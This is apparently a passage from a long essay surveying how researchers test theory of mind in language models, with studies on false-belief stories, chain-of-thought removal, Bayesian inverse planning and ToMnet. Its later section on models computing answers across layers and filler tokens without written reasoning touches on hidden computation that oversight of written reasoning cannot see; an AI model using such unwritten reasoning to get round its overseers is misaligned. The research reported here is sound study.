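Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their log odds shifted reliably towards the new place when the character had been present for the move. A sensitive model can still get half the passages wrong. For example, a model that gives "garage" a probability of 90% when David is away and 70% when he is present prefers "garage" both times, but it is right only when he is away. The 41 models' average accuracy was 56.4%. The best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters,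 reached 74.5%. Trott and colleagues report averages and not joint scores, so the 74.5% could reflect full success on some stories or a rule that fails the same versions of every story.

Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Once the researchers took size into account, neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions made a significant difference. But the trend is loose, and OLMo 2 did worse with 32 billion parameters than with 13 billion. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, including several with about 70 billion parameters, all were sensitive to what the character knew, but none scored above 73.4%.

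The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which 613 people each completed one passage. They were right 82.7% of the time, and the character's presence or absence changed their answers more than it changed any model's. Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' word probabilities could account for the human answers. They predicted people's answers from a model's log odds, the verb and the order of the places, then added whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction for every model, so people were responding to something about the character's knowledge that the probabilities did not capture.

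By contrast, both people and models were more likely to name the old place after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the effect in people was about as large as the average effect across the models. English speakers often say that someone "thinks" something when it may not be true, so a learner could pick up this association from text alone.

*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the reasoning behind the comparison. If word predictability accounted for everything people do on the task, exposure to language might be enough to produce their theory of mind. If what the character knows has an effect beyond that of word predictability, people probably draw on something else, such as experience outside language or an innate ability. By this reasoning, the statistics of language can explain the "thinks" effect and some, but not all, of people's sensitivity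 to what the character knows.

The negative half of that conclusion is less secure than the positive half, because a model's failure shows only that this network did not extract enough from its text, while a success shows that text was sufficient for it. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, partly because their makers don't disclose how they train them. Still, these 41 models learned from far more text than any person encounters, so people clearly either learn more from less language or learn from other sources.

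### Failures to look for

The most familiar problem is that a model may have memorised the test items. New wording prevents it from reciting a published answer, but it may still recognise the plot, as Claude's remark about the "classic" task illustrates. Keller and Eisenmann report that when Zhuang Chen and others wrote a set of theory-of-mind questions from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. Ullman declined to publish a systematic way of generating altered items because a model could then train on them, and passing would no longer show what the model had learned. When a model's training data is public, as OLMo's is, researchers can search it for the test items.

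To check whether a system relies on single words or favours one answer, researchers need versions of the test in which that word or bias would lead to a wrong answer. In one story from a test by Strachan and colleagues, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the question is whether she knew that they were new. In every story of this test, the right answer is that the speaker did not know. Llama 2 outperformed people, with a perfect score in all but one of its runs. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, this advantage proved illusory, apparently because Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker did not know regardless. GPT-4 did worse than people on the original test because it usually replied that the story did not give enough information. When asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, it got every story right.

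In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) used alterations to find the step at which models fail when a mislabelled container is transparent. GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the label was misleading it. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she looked and *recognised what was inside* raised it to 90%. With a control sentence of the same length, in which she recognised what the label said, accuracy was only 27%, so the extra words alone do not explain the gain.

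Pi and colleagues found that GPT-4 could use the information that someone knew the contents but often failed to infer this knowledge from what she could see. Keller and Eisenmann read this as a gap in the model's knowledge of the world, not in its ability to represent beliefs. But inferring what someone knows from what they see is also a basic part of understanding minds. "A partial grasp of belief" is a fair description of this result and a more useful one than "passed" or "failed".

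### Games instead of stories

A player in a game can't rely on remembering how a story ends. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and several models play repeated games against computer opponents. In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, and the computer is an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employer adapts to the employee's choices and also anticipates how its own choices will influence them.

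GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. When the researchers asked only for a choice, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned less. DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds, so it barely responded to the employer. The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters in place of the usual names, against opponents that reasoned at three depths. GPT-5 beat the human average at each depth and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

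This shows that GPT-5 can adapt to another player over many rounds, which the stories don't test. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 attributes beliefs, because the opponents were algorithms, and a player can exploit an algorithm by finding the pattern in its moves. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of strategic reasoning to the choices. In the first game, the model that best fitted GPT-5's choices was one in which a player considers what the opponent expects. But that model predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice in 43% of rounds, and it actually did so in 53%. GPT-5 also saw a record of the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and it reasoned at length before choosing, so its success is not evidence that it could do this without the record or the written reasoning.

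### Does brittleness show absence?

Several of these researchers warn against concluding from a model's failures that it has no theory of mind. People who plainly have one also make mistakes on altered stories, and they get about one in six of Trott and colleagues' simple passages wrong. The word "thinks" affects their answers about as much as it affects an average model's. If human intuition about minds is this brittle, similar failures can't prove that a network lacks it. De Haan and colleagues add that a model may have the ability but lose access to it when a prompt is odd, and so miss an answer it could have found.

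This point is correct but limited, and it weakens Ullman's analogy with multiplication. Someone who can't do 213 × 261 in her head may still know how to multiply, as she will show if we give her a pencil. The equivalent test for a language model is to remove a difficulty unrelated to beliefs and see whether it then answers correctly. Pi and colleagues did almost exactly this, and GPT-4 recovered while GPT-3.5 reached only 54%, barely above chance. The two models' failures looked the same at first, but only GPT-4's came mostly from the difficulty that was removed.

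This defence is limited, however, because it has to apply to the successes as well as the failures, and a model that answers "drawer" in every version has no successes that need explaining. The kind of change that disturbs the answer also matters. A person may overlook that a box is transparent, but an extra space between two sentences would not change her mind about what Sam believes. A model's errors are compatible with knowledge of what a character thinks if they resemble people's errors and disappear when the story spells out what the character saw. Answers that depend on the label, the verb or the order of the places, regardless of what the character saw, are not compatible with that knowledge, even if the model's average score is high.

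## Taking the written reasoning away

A model that gets every version of the key story right may still depend on what it writes before it answers. Claude and GPT-5 produced chains of thought in most of the tests on which they did well, so we can't tell from those results whether either could have answered immediately. To find out whether a model can make a prediction without written reasoning, researchers have to stop it from writing out any steps.

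### Same model, same stories, no steps

The basic procedure is to give one model the same stories twice. The first time it must answer immediately, and the second time it may reason first. The parameters should be the same both times, since two different models differ in much more than whether they write out steps. Some recent models make this easy. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a switch that turns thinking off by putting an empty block where the chain of thought would go. If a model's parameters are public, researchers can also skip the writing and read off the probabilities the model assigns to "drawer" and "box", as Trott and colleagues did.

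If the model gets all four versions of most stories right when it answers immediately, it can make the predictions without written reasoning, even if it would do better with a chain of thought. The difference between its scores with and without a chain of thought measures how much the writing helps. But writing probably helps with any task that involves keeping track of several facts, so a gain on belief stories may have nothing to do with beliefs.

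Researchers can check this with control stories that make similar demands but don't involve anyone's mind. The photograph test, which asks where the key is in a picture taken before Ben moved it, is one source of these. Let *I* be accuracy with an immediate answer and *R* accuracy with reasoning. The part of the gain that is specific to beliefs is then

$$(R_{\text{belief}} - I_{\text{belief}}) - (R_{\text{photo}} - I_{\text{photo}})$$

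Suppose a model gets 70% of the belief stories right when it answers immediately and 85% when it reasons in writing first. On the photograph stories, its accuracy rises from 80% to 92%. Reasoning adds 15 points on beliefs and 12 on photographs, so only 3 points are specific to beliefs. Someone who tested only the belief stories would credit all 15 points to better reasoning about minds.

Even the 3-point difference is doubtful. Reasoning removes half of the errors on beliefs, where the score rises from 70% to 85%, but more than half on photographs, where it rises from 80% to 92%. Measured in log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, the gain is 0.89 on beliefs and 1.06 on photographs, so reasoning seems to help slightly less with beliefs. Both scales would rank the gains in the same order if the model's immediate score were the same on both kinds of story, so researchers should choose control stories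 that are equally hard for it. They also need many stories, because with 100 of each kind and independent answers, the standard error of the difference in this example would be between 7 and 8 points.

### Nine models on three tests

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on three multiple-choice tests. ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state, and ToMATO tests whether a model can work out what the speakers in a conversation think, want or feel. The hardest is *HI-TOM*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2023), which covers beliefs about beliefs.

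In one HI-TOM story, five people enter a workshop where a pear is in a red chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, and then Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves, and Isabella puts it back in the red chest. Each story has five questions. The zeroth-order question is where the pear really is, a first-order question is where Charlotte thinks it is, and a second-order question is where Emma thinks Charlotte thinks it is. The fourth-order question involves four people's thoughts, one inside another.

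Half of the stories also contain lies. In this one, Aiden later tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer. According to a note attached to the story, listeners trust a speaker who left the room after they did. So Charlotte now thinks the pear is in the drawer, while Isabella, who left after Aiden, does not believe him. Rules like these make the test partly one of following instructions, and probably few people could answer the fourth-order questions intuitively. A model that needs written steps to answer them could still have an ordinary intuitive grasp of where Anna will look for her key.

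Only the two Qwen3 models allow a comparison with the same parameters. These are their scores in per cent:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| HI-TOM, all questions | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| Zeroth order | 84.6 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 100 |
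| First order | 66.7 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| Second order | 52.9 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| Third order | 37.9 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| Fourth order | 36.7 | 20.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

Thinking helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HI-TOM, it helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Gong and colleagues also varied how much OpenAI's o3 reasoned before answering. Its accuracy on HI-TOM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at the highest, but the setting made almost no difference on the other two tests. They conclude that long deliberation can make a model worse at theory of mind, and that moderate reasoning is best.

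The zeroth-order questions are the closest thing to a control in these data, because they don't involve anyone's beliefs. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score by 14.6 points on first-order questions and 2.9 points on zeroth-order ones, a difference of 11.7 points. But the zeroth-order questions are a poor control, because finding where the pear really is requires only the last move, and the model already scored 97.1%, so it had almost no room to improve. A better control question would be "Where was the pear when Charlotte left the workshop?" In stories without lies, it has the same answer as the question about her belief and requires the same search through the story, but it doesn't mention what she thinks.

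### Steps where there should be none

A non-reasoning model can still reason in its answer if the prompt allows it. HI-TOM has two prompts, one for the answer alone and one for a step-by-step explanation as well. When He and colleagues compared the two prompts in 2023, the steps made little difference to GPT-4, which scored 58.1% without them and 59.9% with them.

Step-by-step prompting made more difference to the models that Gong and colleagues tested. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B scored 52.5% on the plain prompt and 64.7% on the step-by-step prompt. DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.5% and 72.3%. The averages of these pairs, 58.6% and 69.4%, exactly match the two models' "without reasoning" scores in the main comparison. That comparison therefore seems to pool answers from both prompts, so about half of the answers labelled "without reasoning" probably came with written steps.

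If so, the comparison understates what the steps contribute. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B scored 68.0%, which is 9.4 points above the pooled figure but 15.5 points above its score on the plain prompt. Even 15.5 points may be too low, since the plain prompt only asks the model not to explain itself. A strict test would prevent the model from explaining itself, for example by accepting only a single letter as the whole output.

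### Answers cut off before the end

The other problem affects the reasoning models. Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English at roughly four or five characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HI-TOM cluster at this length, so many of them may be cases where the model ran out of tokens before answering, rather than cases where it reasoned its way to a wrong answer. The paper's appendix plots the lengths of right and wrong answers but doesn't count those that reached the limit.

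Another of their experiments makes this explanation more plausible. They stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer from what it had written so far. Its score on HI-TOM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, almost 15 points above its score with thinking off. So reasoning, which had seemed to harm this model, helped it a lot as long as it reached an answer.

Gong and colleagues interpret this as a cure for overthinking, in which a model finds the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Stopping early would help whether a model was overthinking or running into the limit, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Raising the limit would be an easy way to tell. If R1 and Qwen3-8B then finished their chains and answered correctly, the limit had caused their errors. If they finished and were still wrong on questions they got right when stopped early, they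 were overthinking. The same applies to o3 if the limit included its hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons longer reaches a limit more often.

The same doubt applies to their finding about answer options. When they removed the list of options from HI-TOM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's score in thinking mode rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B got slightly worse with thinking off. In an example they print, the model's reasoning jumps from option to option in search of a reason to choose one, whereas without options it works through the story in order. The gains may reflect a real weakness in how these models reason, but the reasoning may also have been short enough to finish once there was no list of fifteen containers to go through.

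The results on ToMATO are harder to explain away, because R1's errors there were less concentrated at the limit. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 1,000 tokens of thinking, it scored 72.8%, better than with unrestricted thinking but no better than the 73.2% it scored with thinking off. Written steps do not seem to help the model with conversations of this kind, which require at most a belief about a belief.

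### Evidence that reasoning makes answers more robust

De Haan and colleagues came to a more favourable view of written reasoning. On five of their seven alterations to classic stories, Claude lost 30 points when they turned its thinking off. The difference was much smaller on most of their other tests. Claude had a perfect score on ordinary first- and second-order false-belief stories with thinking on or off. It also did equally well either way on stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffs, with one or two partial mistakes each time. Claude can therefore make correct predictions about familiar kinds of story without writing out its reasoning, and the writing matters mainly when a detail of the story conflicts with the usual plot.

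In one of their examples, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that he believes the box contains Nike shoes, and added that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys in and knew that his own label was wrong. The model had what it needed to answer correctly, but its first answer followed the label.

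The Imposing Memory test comes close to having a built-in control, because after a long story, some questions are about what the characters think of each other's thoughts and others are only about facts. With thinking on, Claude answered every question correctly. With thinking off, it averaged 87.5% on the questions about minds and about 95% on the questions about facts, so reasoning added roughly 8 points more on minds than on facts. Claude lost all of its points about minds on a handful of questions at one level of difficulty, so this illustrates the method but is weak evidence.

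De Haan and colleagues suggest that training models to reason doesn't give them new abilities in theory of mind, but makes them more reliable at finding answers that they could already find some of the time. They propose testing this by giving a model without such training several attempts at each question. If it succeeds on any one attempt with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

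$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Checking whether any of ten attempts is right would be informative for HI-TOM, which has fifteen options, but useless for the key story, where a model that picks "drawer" or "box" at random would be right at least once in 99.9% of cases.

They also reprint scores that are evidence against a simple benefit from reasoning. Hyunwoo Kim and others tested o3-mini on reworded Sally-Anne stories. At low effort, it got 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions right. At medium effort, it scored 90.5% and 38.5%, and at high effort it got almost every false-belief question right but most true-belief questions wrong. The longer it reasoned, the more it behaved as if every character were mistaken. Its average was about 64% at every setting, so reasoning changed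 which answer it gave more often without making it more accurate overall. With more effort, OpenAI's o1 instead improved on true-belief questions, from 37% to 49%, while its false-belief score stayed above 95%.

### "Some" and "or"

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found a similar change in how models understand ordinary remarks. If a speaker says "Some boys play", most listeners conclude that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew they all were playing would have said so. This inference relies on an assumption about what the speaker knows. A literal reading is also possible, since the sentence is still logically true if all the boys play. Similarly, listeners usually take "A or B" to mean "A or B, but not both".

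The researchers kept each model's parameters fixed, varied only how much it reasoned, and recorded which reading it chose. In one set of 300 sentences with "some", Qwen3-8B took "some" to imply "not all" 38.8% of the time with reasoning off and 1.1% of the time after it had finished reasoning. With more reasoning, 30 of the 40 open models tested became more literal about "some", "or" or both, as did GPT-5. Four of the open models became less literal, as did DeepSeek-V4, and the direction of Claude's change depended on the format of the question.

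To see when the reading changed, they cut off each chain of thought at various points and made the model answer from what it had written so far. After 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 52% of the time, more often than with no thinking. Its answers then became more literal as the reasoning continued. In about two thirds of the chains, it gave the everyday reading at some early point and the literal one at the end. Unlike Gong and colleagues' limit, this method gives an answer at every length, showing how the answer develops. It also gave the model up to 8,192 tokens to finish reasoning on its own.

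Neither reading of "some" is an error, and reasoning did not make the models worse at understanding speakers in general. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points more accurate in one test of indirect answers and 10.7 points more accurate on figurative language. To understand the reply "I wore gloves" to the question "Did you leave fingerprints?", a reader has to work out why the speaker said it, and written steps can help with that. With "some", the models tend to use the steps to check what the sentence strictly implies.

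Kou and colleagues also found that training a model to reason can change the answers it gives without thinking. With thinking turned off, a version of OLMo-3 chose the everyday reading of "some" 75.6% of the time before its developers trained it on examples of written reasoning, and 39.7% of the time afterward. In another model family, training on a reasoning model's output raised the figure from 41.0% to 85.9%. So when researchers turn off a reasoning model's thinking, they measure what the trained network does without written steps, not the intuition it had before it learned to reason. Its answers still count as "unwritten" because they don't rely on those steps.

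### How much a model can do without writing

The false-belief task is short, and a model that can do it without written reasoning might be able to do little else that way. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how hard a task can be before models need a chain of thought. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. To prevent written reasoning, they adapted the prompt to each benchmark and restricted the output format so that nothing could come before the answer.

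They measured difficulty by how long a person takes to solve a question with pen, paper and a calculator. For each model, they then fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to this time *t*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta \log t)}}$$

A model's horizon is the time $t$ at which the chance is 50%, which happens when $\log t = \alpha / \beta$. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled roughly every year, although the data are compatible with a doubling time anywhere from five and a half months to almost two years. Horizons for software tasks on which models are allowed to write out their reasoning have grown about twice as fast.

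The three-minute figure is approximate. The researchers had no human times for some benchmarks and used Claude's estimates instead, and some questions test recall more than reasoning. But models trained to reason may do unusually badly when they have to answer at once, so Ward and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound. The figure also combines all the subject areas, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-5.5 predicts what people believe.

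Most adults need far less than three minutes to read the key story and say where Anna will look. If a model as strong as GPT-5.5 gets such a story wrong when it answers immediately, the amount of reasoning required is unlikely to be the cause. A long HI-TOM story with a fourth-order question might well take a person several minutes, so a model could fail it simply because it can't do enough reasoning without writing it out.

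### Steps that nobody writes

A task that takes a person three minutes usually involves several steps. A model that does an equivalent task without writing may compute the answer in stages, from layer to layer within a forward pass. In the key story, an early layer could represent that Anna was away when Ben moved the key, a middle layer could combine this with where she had put it, and a late layer could make "drawer" the more likely answer.

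In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) show that this happens in arithmetic. They gave DeepSeek-V3 short systems of equations, in which each unknown is needed to calculate the next, and had it answer immediately. At the position where the model gave its answer, they translated each layer's activations into the words or numbers those activations most favoured. The model had written down no working, but the quantities needed for the calculation appeared in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, the same order in which a person would work through the problem.

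A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another in this way. Models can partly get around this limit without writing any reasoning. Brauer and colleagues confirm earlier findings that some large models answer certain questions more accurately when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. Each dot adds a position at which the network can compute, and later positions can use the results through attention. The researchers could change the final answer by changing the activations at these positions, so the model was using what it had computed there.

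A model that answers after a row of dots has written no reasoning, but it has done more computation than a model that answers immediately. To test what a model can do in a single forward pass, researchers therefore have to exclude filler as well as reasoning, and the answer should be a single token. Even then, the network could go through several internal steps before it answers "drawer". To find out whether models track beliefs through such steps, researchers have to study the activations. They can also test what happens to the prediction when they suppress the J-space, the small part of the activations that carries concepts a model is ready to put into words.

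## Comparing the system with models that infer explicitly

We can test whether a network infers what Anna thinks by comparing it with a model that certainly does. Cognitive scientists have written models in which every step of the inference is visible, so we can calculate how the models' answers should change when a detail of the story changes. If a network carries out a similar inference, its answers should change in similar ways.

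### Working backwards from what Anna does

The best-known models of this kind use Bayesian inverse planning. They assume that people tend to choose the action that they believe will get them what they want at the lowest cost. An observer who sees the action can then reason backwards to the beliefs and desires behind it. The observer needs a prior, which is the probability of each combination of belief *b* and desire *d* before the action, and a likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that belief and desire would take action *a*. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each combination after the action:

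$$P(b, d \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid b, d)\,P(b, d)}{\sum_{b', d'} P(a \mid b', d')\,P(b', d')}$$

Suppose Anna comes in, walks past the box by the door and opens the drawer at the far end of the room. The observer doesn't know whether she saw Ben move the key, so it is equally likely beforehand that she thinks the key is in the drawer or in the box. There is an 80% chance that she wants the key and a 20% chance that she wants stamps, which she knows are in the drawer. Getting what she wants is worth 3 to her. Reaching the box costs nothing and reaching the drawer costs 2. Let *U* be the value that Anna expects from a place minus the cost of getting there. She usually picks the better place, but not always:

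$$P(\text{drawer} \mid b, d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_{\text{drawer}} - U_{\text{box}})}}$$

If she wants the key and thinks it is in the drawer, the drawer is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and the box 0, so the probability that she goes to the drawer is 73%. If she thinks the key is in the box, the drawer is worth −2 and the box 3, and the probability that she goes to the drawer is below 1%. If she wants stamps, that probability is 73% wherever she thinks the key is.

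| What Anna wants | Where she thinks the key is | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | drawer | 0.40 | 0.731 | 0.292 | 66.3% |
| key | box | 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.6% |
| stamps | drawer | 0.10 | 0.731 | 0.073 | 16.6% |
| stamps | box | 0.10 | 0.731 | 0.073 | 16.6% |

Her walk raises the probability that she thinks the key is in the drawer from 50% to 83%. It lowers the probability that she wants the key from 80% to 67%, because wanting stamps would also explain the walk. The same likelihoods can be used to predict her action. Multiplying each by its prior probability and adding the products gives 0.44, the probability, before she moved, that she would go to the drawer.

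### How the answers should change

Suppose the drawer and the box trade places, so that the drawer is by the door and the box is at the far end. If Anna opens the drawer, the probability that she thinks the key is there is only 71%, since she may have tried the drawer just because it was close. With the original layout, if the observer saw Anna leave before Ben moved the key, the prior probability that she thinks it is in the drawer rises to 90%. After her walk that probability is 98%, and the probability that she wants the key falls only slightly, from 80% to 78%. Replacing the key with a passport and the drawer with a suitcase doesn't change the probabilities if the priors, values and costs stay the same.

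An explicit model gets all of this from one calculation. A network that has learned to recognise familiar situations has no such calculation to keep its answers consistent, so we expect it to do well on cases like those in its training data and worse on others. Its predictions of actions might also not match its explanations of them.

These differences are useful but not decisive. An explicit model can be coherent and still wrong, for instance if it assumes that Anna minds walking when she doesn't. And a network trained on enough varied cases may give nearly the same answers as the calculation. It may or may not go through the same steps, and that affects what one may attribute to it.

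### A network that learned by watching

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) describe ToMnet, an early network of this kind that they built at DeepMind. They considered Bayesian models too slow for predicting agents in real time and too hard to write by hand for complex agents. ToMnet instead learned from examples of artificial agents moving around small grids with walls and coloured objects.

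The system has three parts, none of which outputs any reasoning steps. A character network turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a vector and adds the vectors up. A mental-state network processes what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction network combines both results with the current state of the grid and outputs predictions, such as the probability of each possible next move and the probability that the agent will end up taking each object.

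In the simplest experiment, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed preferences for certain directions. ToMnet's predictions came close to those of an exact Bayesian calculation. They were better for new agents from the population it had trained on than for agents from other populations. We would expect this weakness in a recogniser, but a Bayesian observer with a prior for the wrong population would also predict badly. However, changing a number is enough to give the Bayesian observer a new prior, whereas ToMnet must either be retrained or have already been trained on both populations.

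Another experiment resembles the case of Anna's walk. Most agents had a favourite object, but a fifth of them were penalised so heavily for moving that they generally took whatever was nearest. If ToMnet was shown an agent making a long trip to an orange object, it predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet gave a lower probability that it would seek green again. Its predictions therefore depended on how far the agent had travelled to reach the object.

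For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could see only two squares in each direction. An agent had to step on a star before collecting its favourite object. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would swap places. If this happened out of its sight, the agent carried on towards the object's old location. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including every swap, yet it correctly predicted that the agents would change course after swaps they could see and mostly ignore those they couldn't. But the agents' vision stopped abruptly at two squares, while ToMnet's predictions changed gradually with distance, so it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

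The pattern was much the same when Rabinowitz and colleagues removed all swaps from the training data. ToMnet then had no training examples of agents acting on false beliefs caused by swaps, so it can't have memorised how such episodes end. But distance alone determines what an agent can see in this world, so a network could pass either by tracking what each agent had seen or by learning only that agents don't react to faraway changes. Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by hiding a nearby object from the agent, or by letting the agent learn about a distant swap in some other way.

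ToMnet could not at first output what an agent believed, so its original predictions were close to automatic. Rabinowitz and colleagues later trained it to predict the agents' beliefs about where the objects were, but this required agents that reported their beliefs at every step. They doubted that the method would scale to the real world, where nobody has such complete reports.

### Successors to ToMnet

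Researchers have since disagreed about how far this success extends. A paper on a variant called ToMnet-N, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), reports accurate predictions on a false-belief test but attributes them mainly to patterns in the training data. False-belief scenarios made up about 10% of that data, so the suspicion is reasonable. Retraining the network without those scenarios would test it, just as Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their network without the swaps.

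Others have extended the method. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts ToMnet to teams, so that one network predicts several kinds of agent from the perspective of different observers. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) converts Sally-Anne stories into graphs of characters, objects and containers. This lets researchers control every detail, including how many beliefs are nested inside one another, so they can move a test story away from the training stories one step at a time and see where the predictions fail. The paper reports generalisation to beliefs about beliefs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) reviews neural networks that predict actions and is more pessimistic, concluding that they often miss the causal structure of behaviour and so generalise poorly.

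### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests this kind of generalisation. It covers goals and preferences, not beliefs, and adapts experiments on infants. In one of these, by Amanda Woodward, infants aged five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, for the bear, than when it reached right, for the ball, so they seemed to expect it to reach for the same object rather than to the same place.

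In the benchmark, simple shapes move around a grid. A network receives eight videos of an agent and then a ninth, which comes in an expected and an unexpected version. Its surprise score for a video is its largest prediction error at any step. It gets a pair right if the unexpected version has the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks with designs based on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next action, one with a feed-forward network to summarise the earlier videos and one with a recurrent network, which reads them in sequence. The third was also recurrent and predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers provided 28,000 simpler episodes for training and validation, and the networks learned these tasks well. The table gives some of their scores on the benchmark itself, in per cent:

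| What the network should expect | Action, feed-forward | Action, recurrent | Video, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to its preferred object in a new place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| A preference belongs to the agent that showed it | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| An efficient agent avoids an inefficient path that takes equally long | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Only a previously efficient agent will be efficient | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
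| With no barrier, the agent goes straight to its goal | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| With a barrier around the goal, the agent fetches the key first | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The feed-forward network scored 26.3%, worse than guessing, because it had learned the location the agent usually went to rather than the object it went for. The recurrent networks predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, whichever object it had preferred before. All three networks were excellent at predicting short paths, but the recurrent ones predicted efficient paths even for agents that had been taking pointless detours.

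Some training videos showed agents consistently choosing a preferred object when both objects were nearby, and others showed agents travelling to a single distant object. The first test in the table required the networks to combine what these showed, and they failed. We would expect a recogniser to fail this way, but Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks may have had trouble with the length of the test videos, which were longer than the training videos that showed preferences.

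*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applied an explicit model to the same tasks. Such a model starts with much of what the networks had to learn, such as that agents have goals and that these may differ between agents. Its success shows that these assumptions are enough for the benchmark, but not that a network couldn't learn them with better training. Gandhi and colleagues' networks were also tiny compared with a language model and were trained only on moving shapes, so their failure doesn't show whether GPT-4o or Claude has intuitive knowledge of other agents.

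### What a question reveals about the speaker

Two other studies compared language models with explicit models. In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, Pan and Bergen (2025) used the fact that a question can reveal what the speaker believes. If Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", listeners tend to conclude that Paul thinks Julian does. If he asks whether John *thinks* so, they are less sure. Their judgment also depends on how likely the claim is to begin with. People find it more plausible that Julian dances salsa if they have read that he is Cuban than if they have read that he is German.

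Their explicit model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener reasons about a speaker who in turn reasons about a listener. Let *b* be how strongly Paul believes that Julian dances salsa and *u* the question he asks. The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who only rules out values of *b* that are too low for the verb in the question. The speaker prefers questions that would tell this listener more and that cost less to say:

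$$P_S(u \mid b) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln P_{L_0}(b \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

Here $P_{L_0}$ is the literal listener's probability, *C* is the cost of the question, and $\alpha$ determines how reliably the speaker picks the best one. The actual listener then combines this model of the speaker with a prior:

$$P_{L_1}(b \mid u) \propto w_u\,P_S(u \mid b) + (1 - w_u)\,P(b)$$

The weight $w_u$, which depends on the verb, is the probability that the question is really about John's state of mind. If the question is instead about whether Julian dances, Paul is presumably unsure, and the listener uses the prior. This last step takes a weighted average of the two terms, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply them, so even an explicit model of belief need not be strictly Bayesian.

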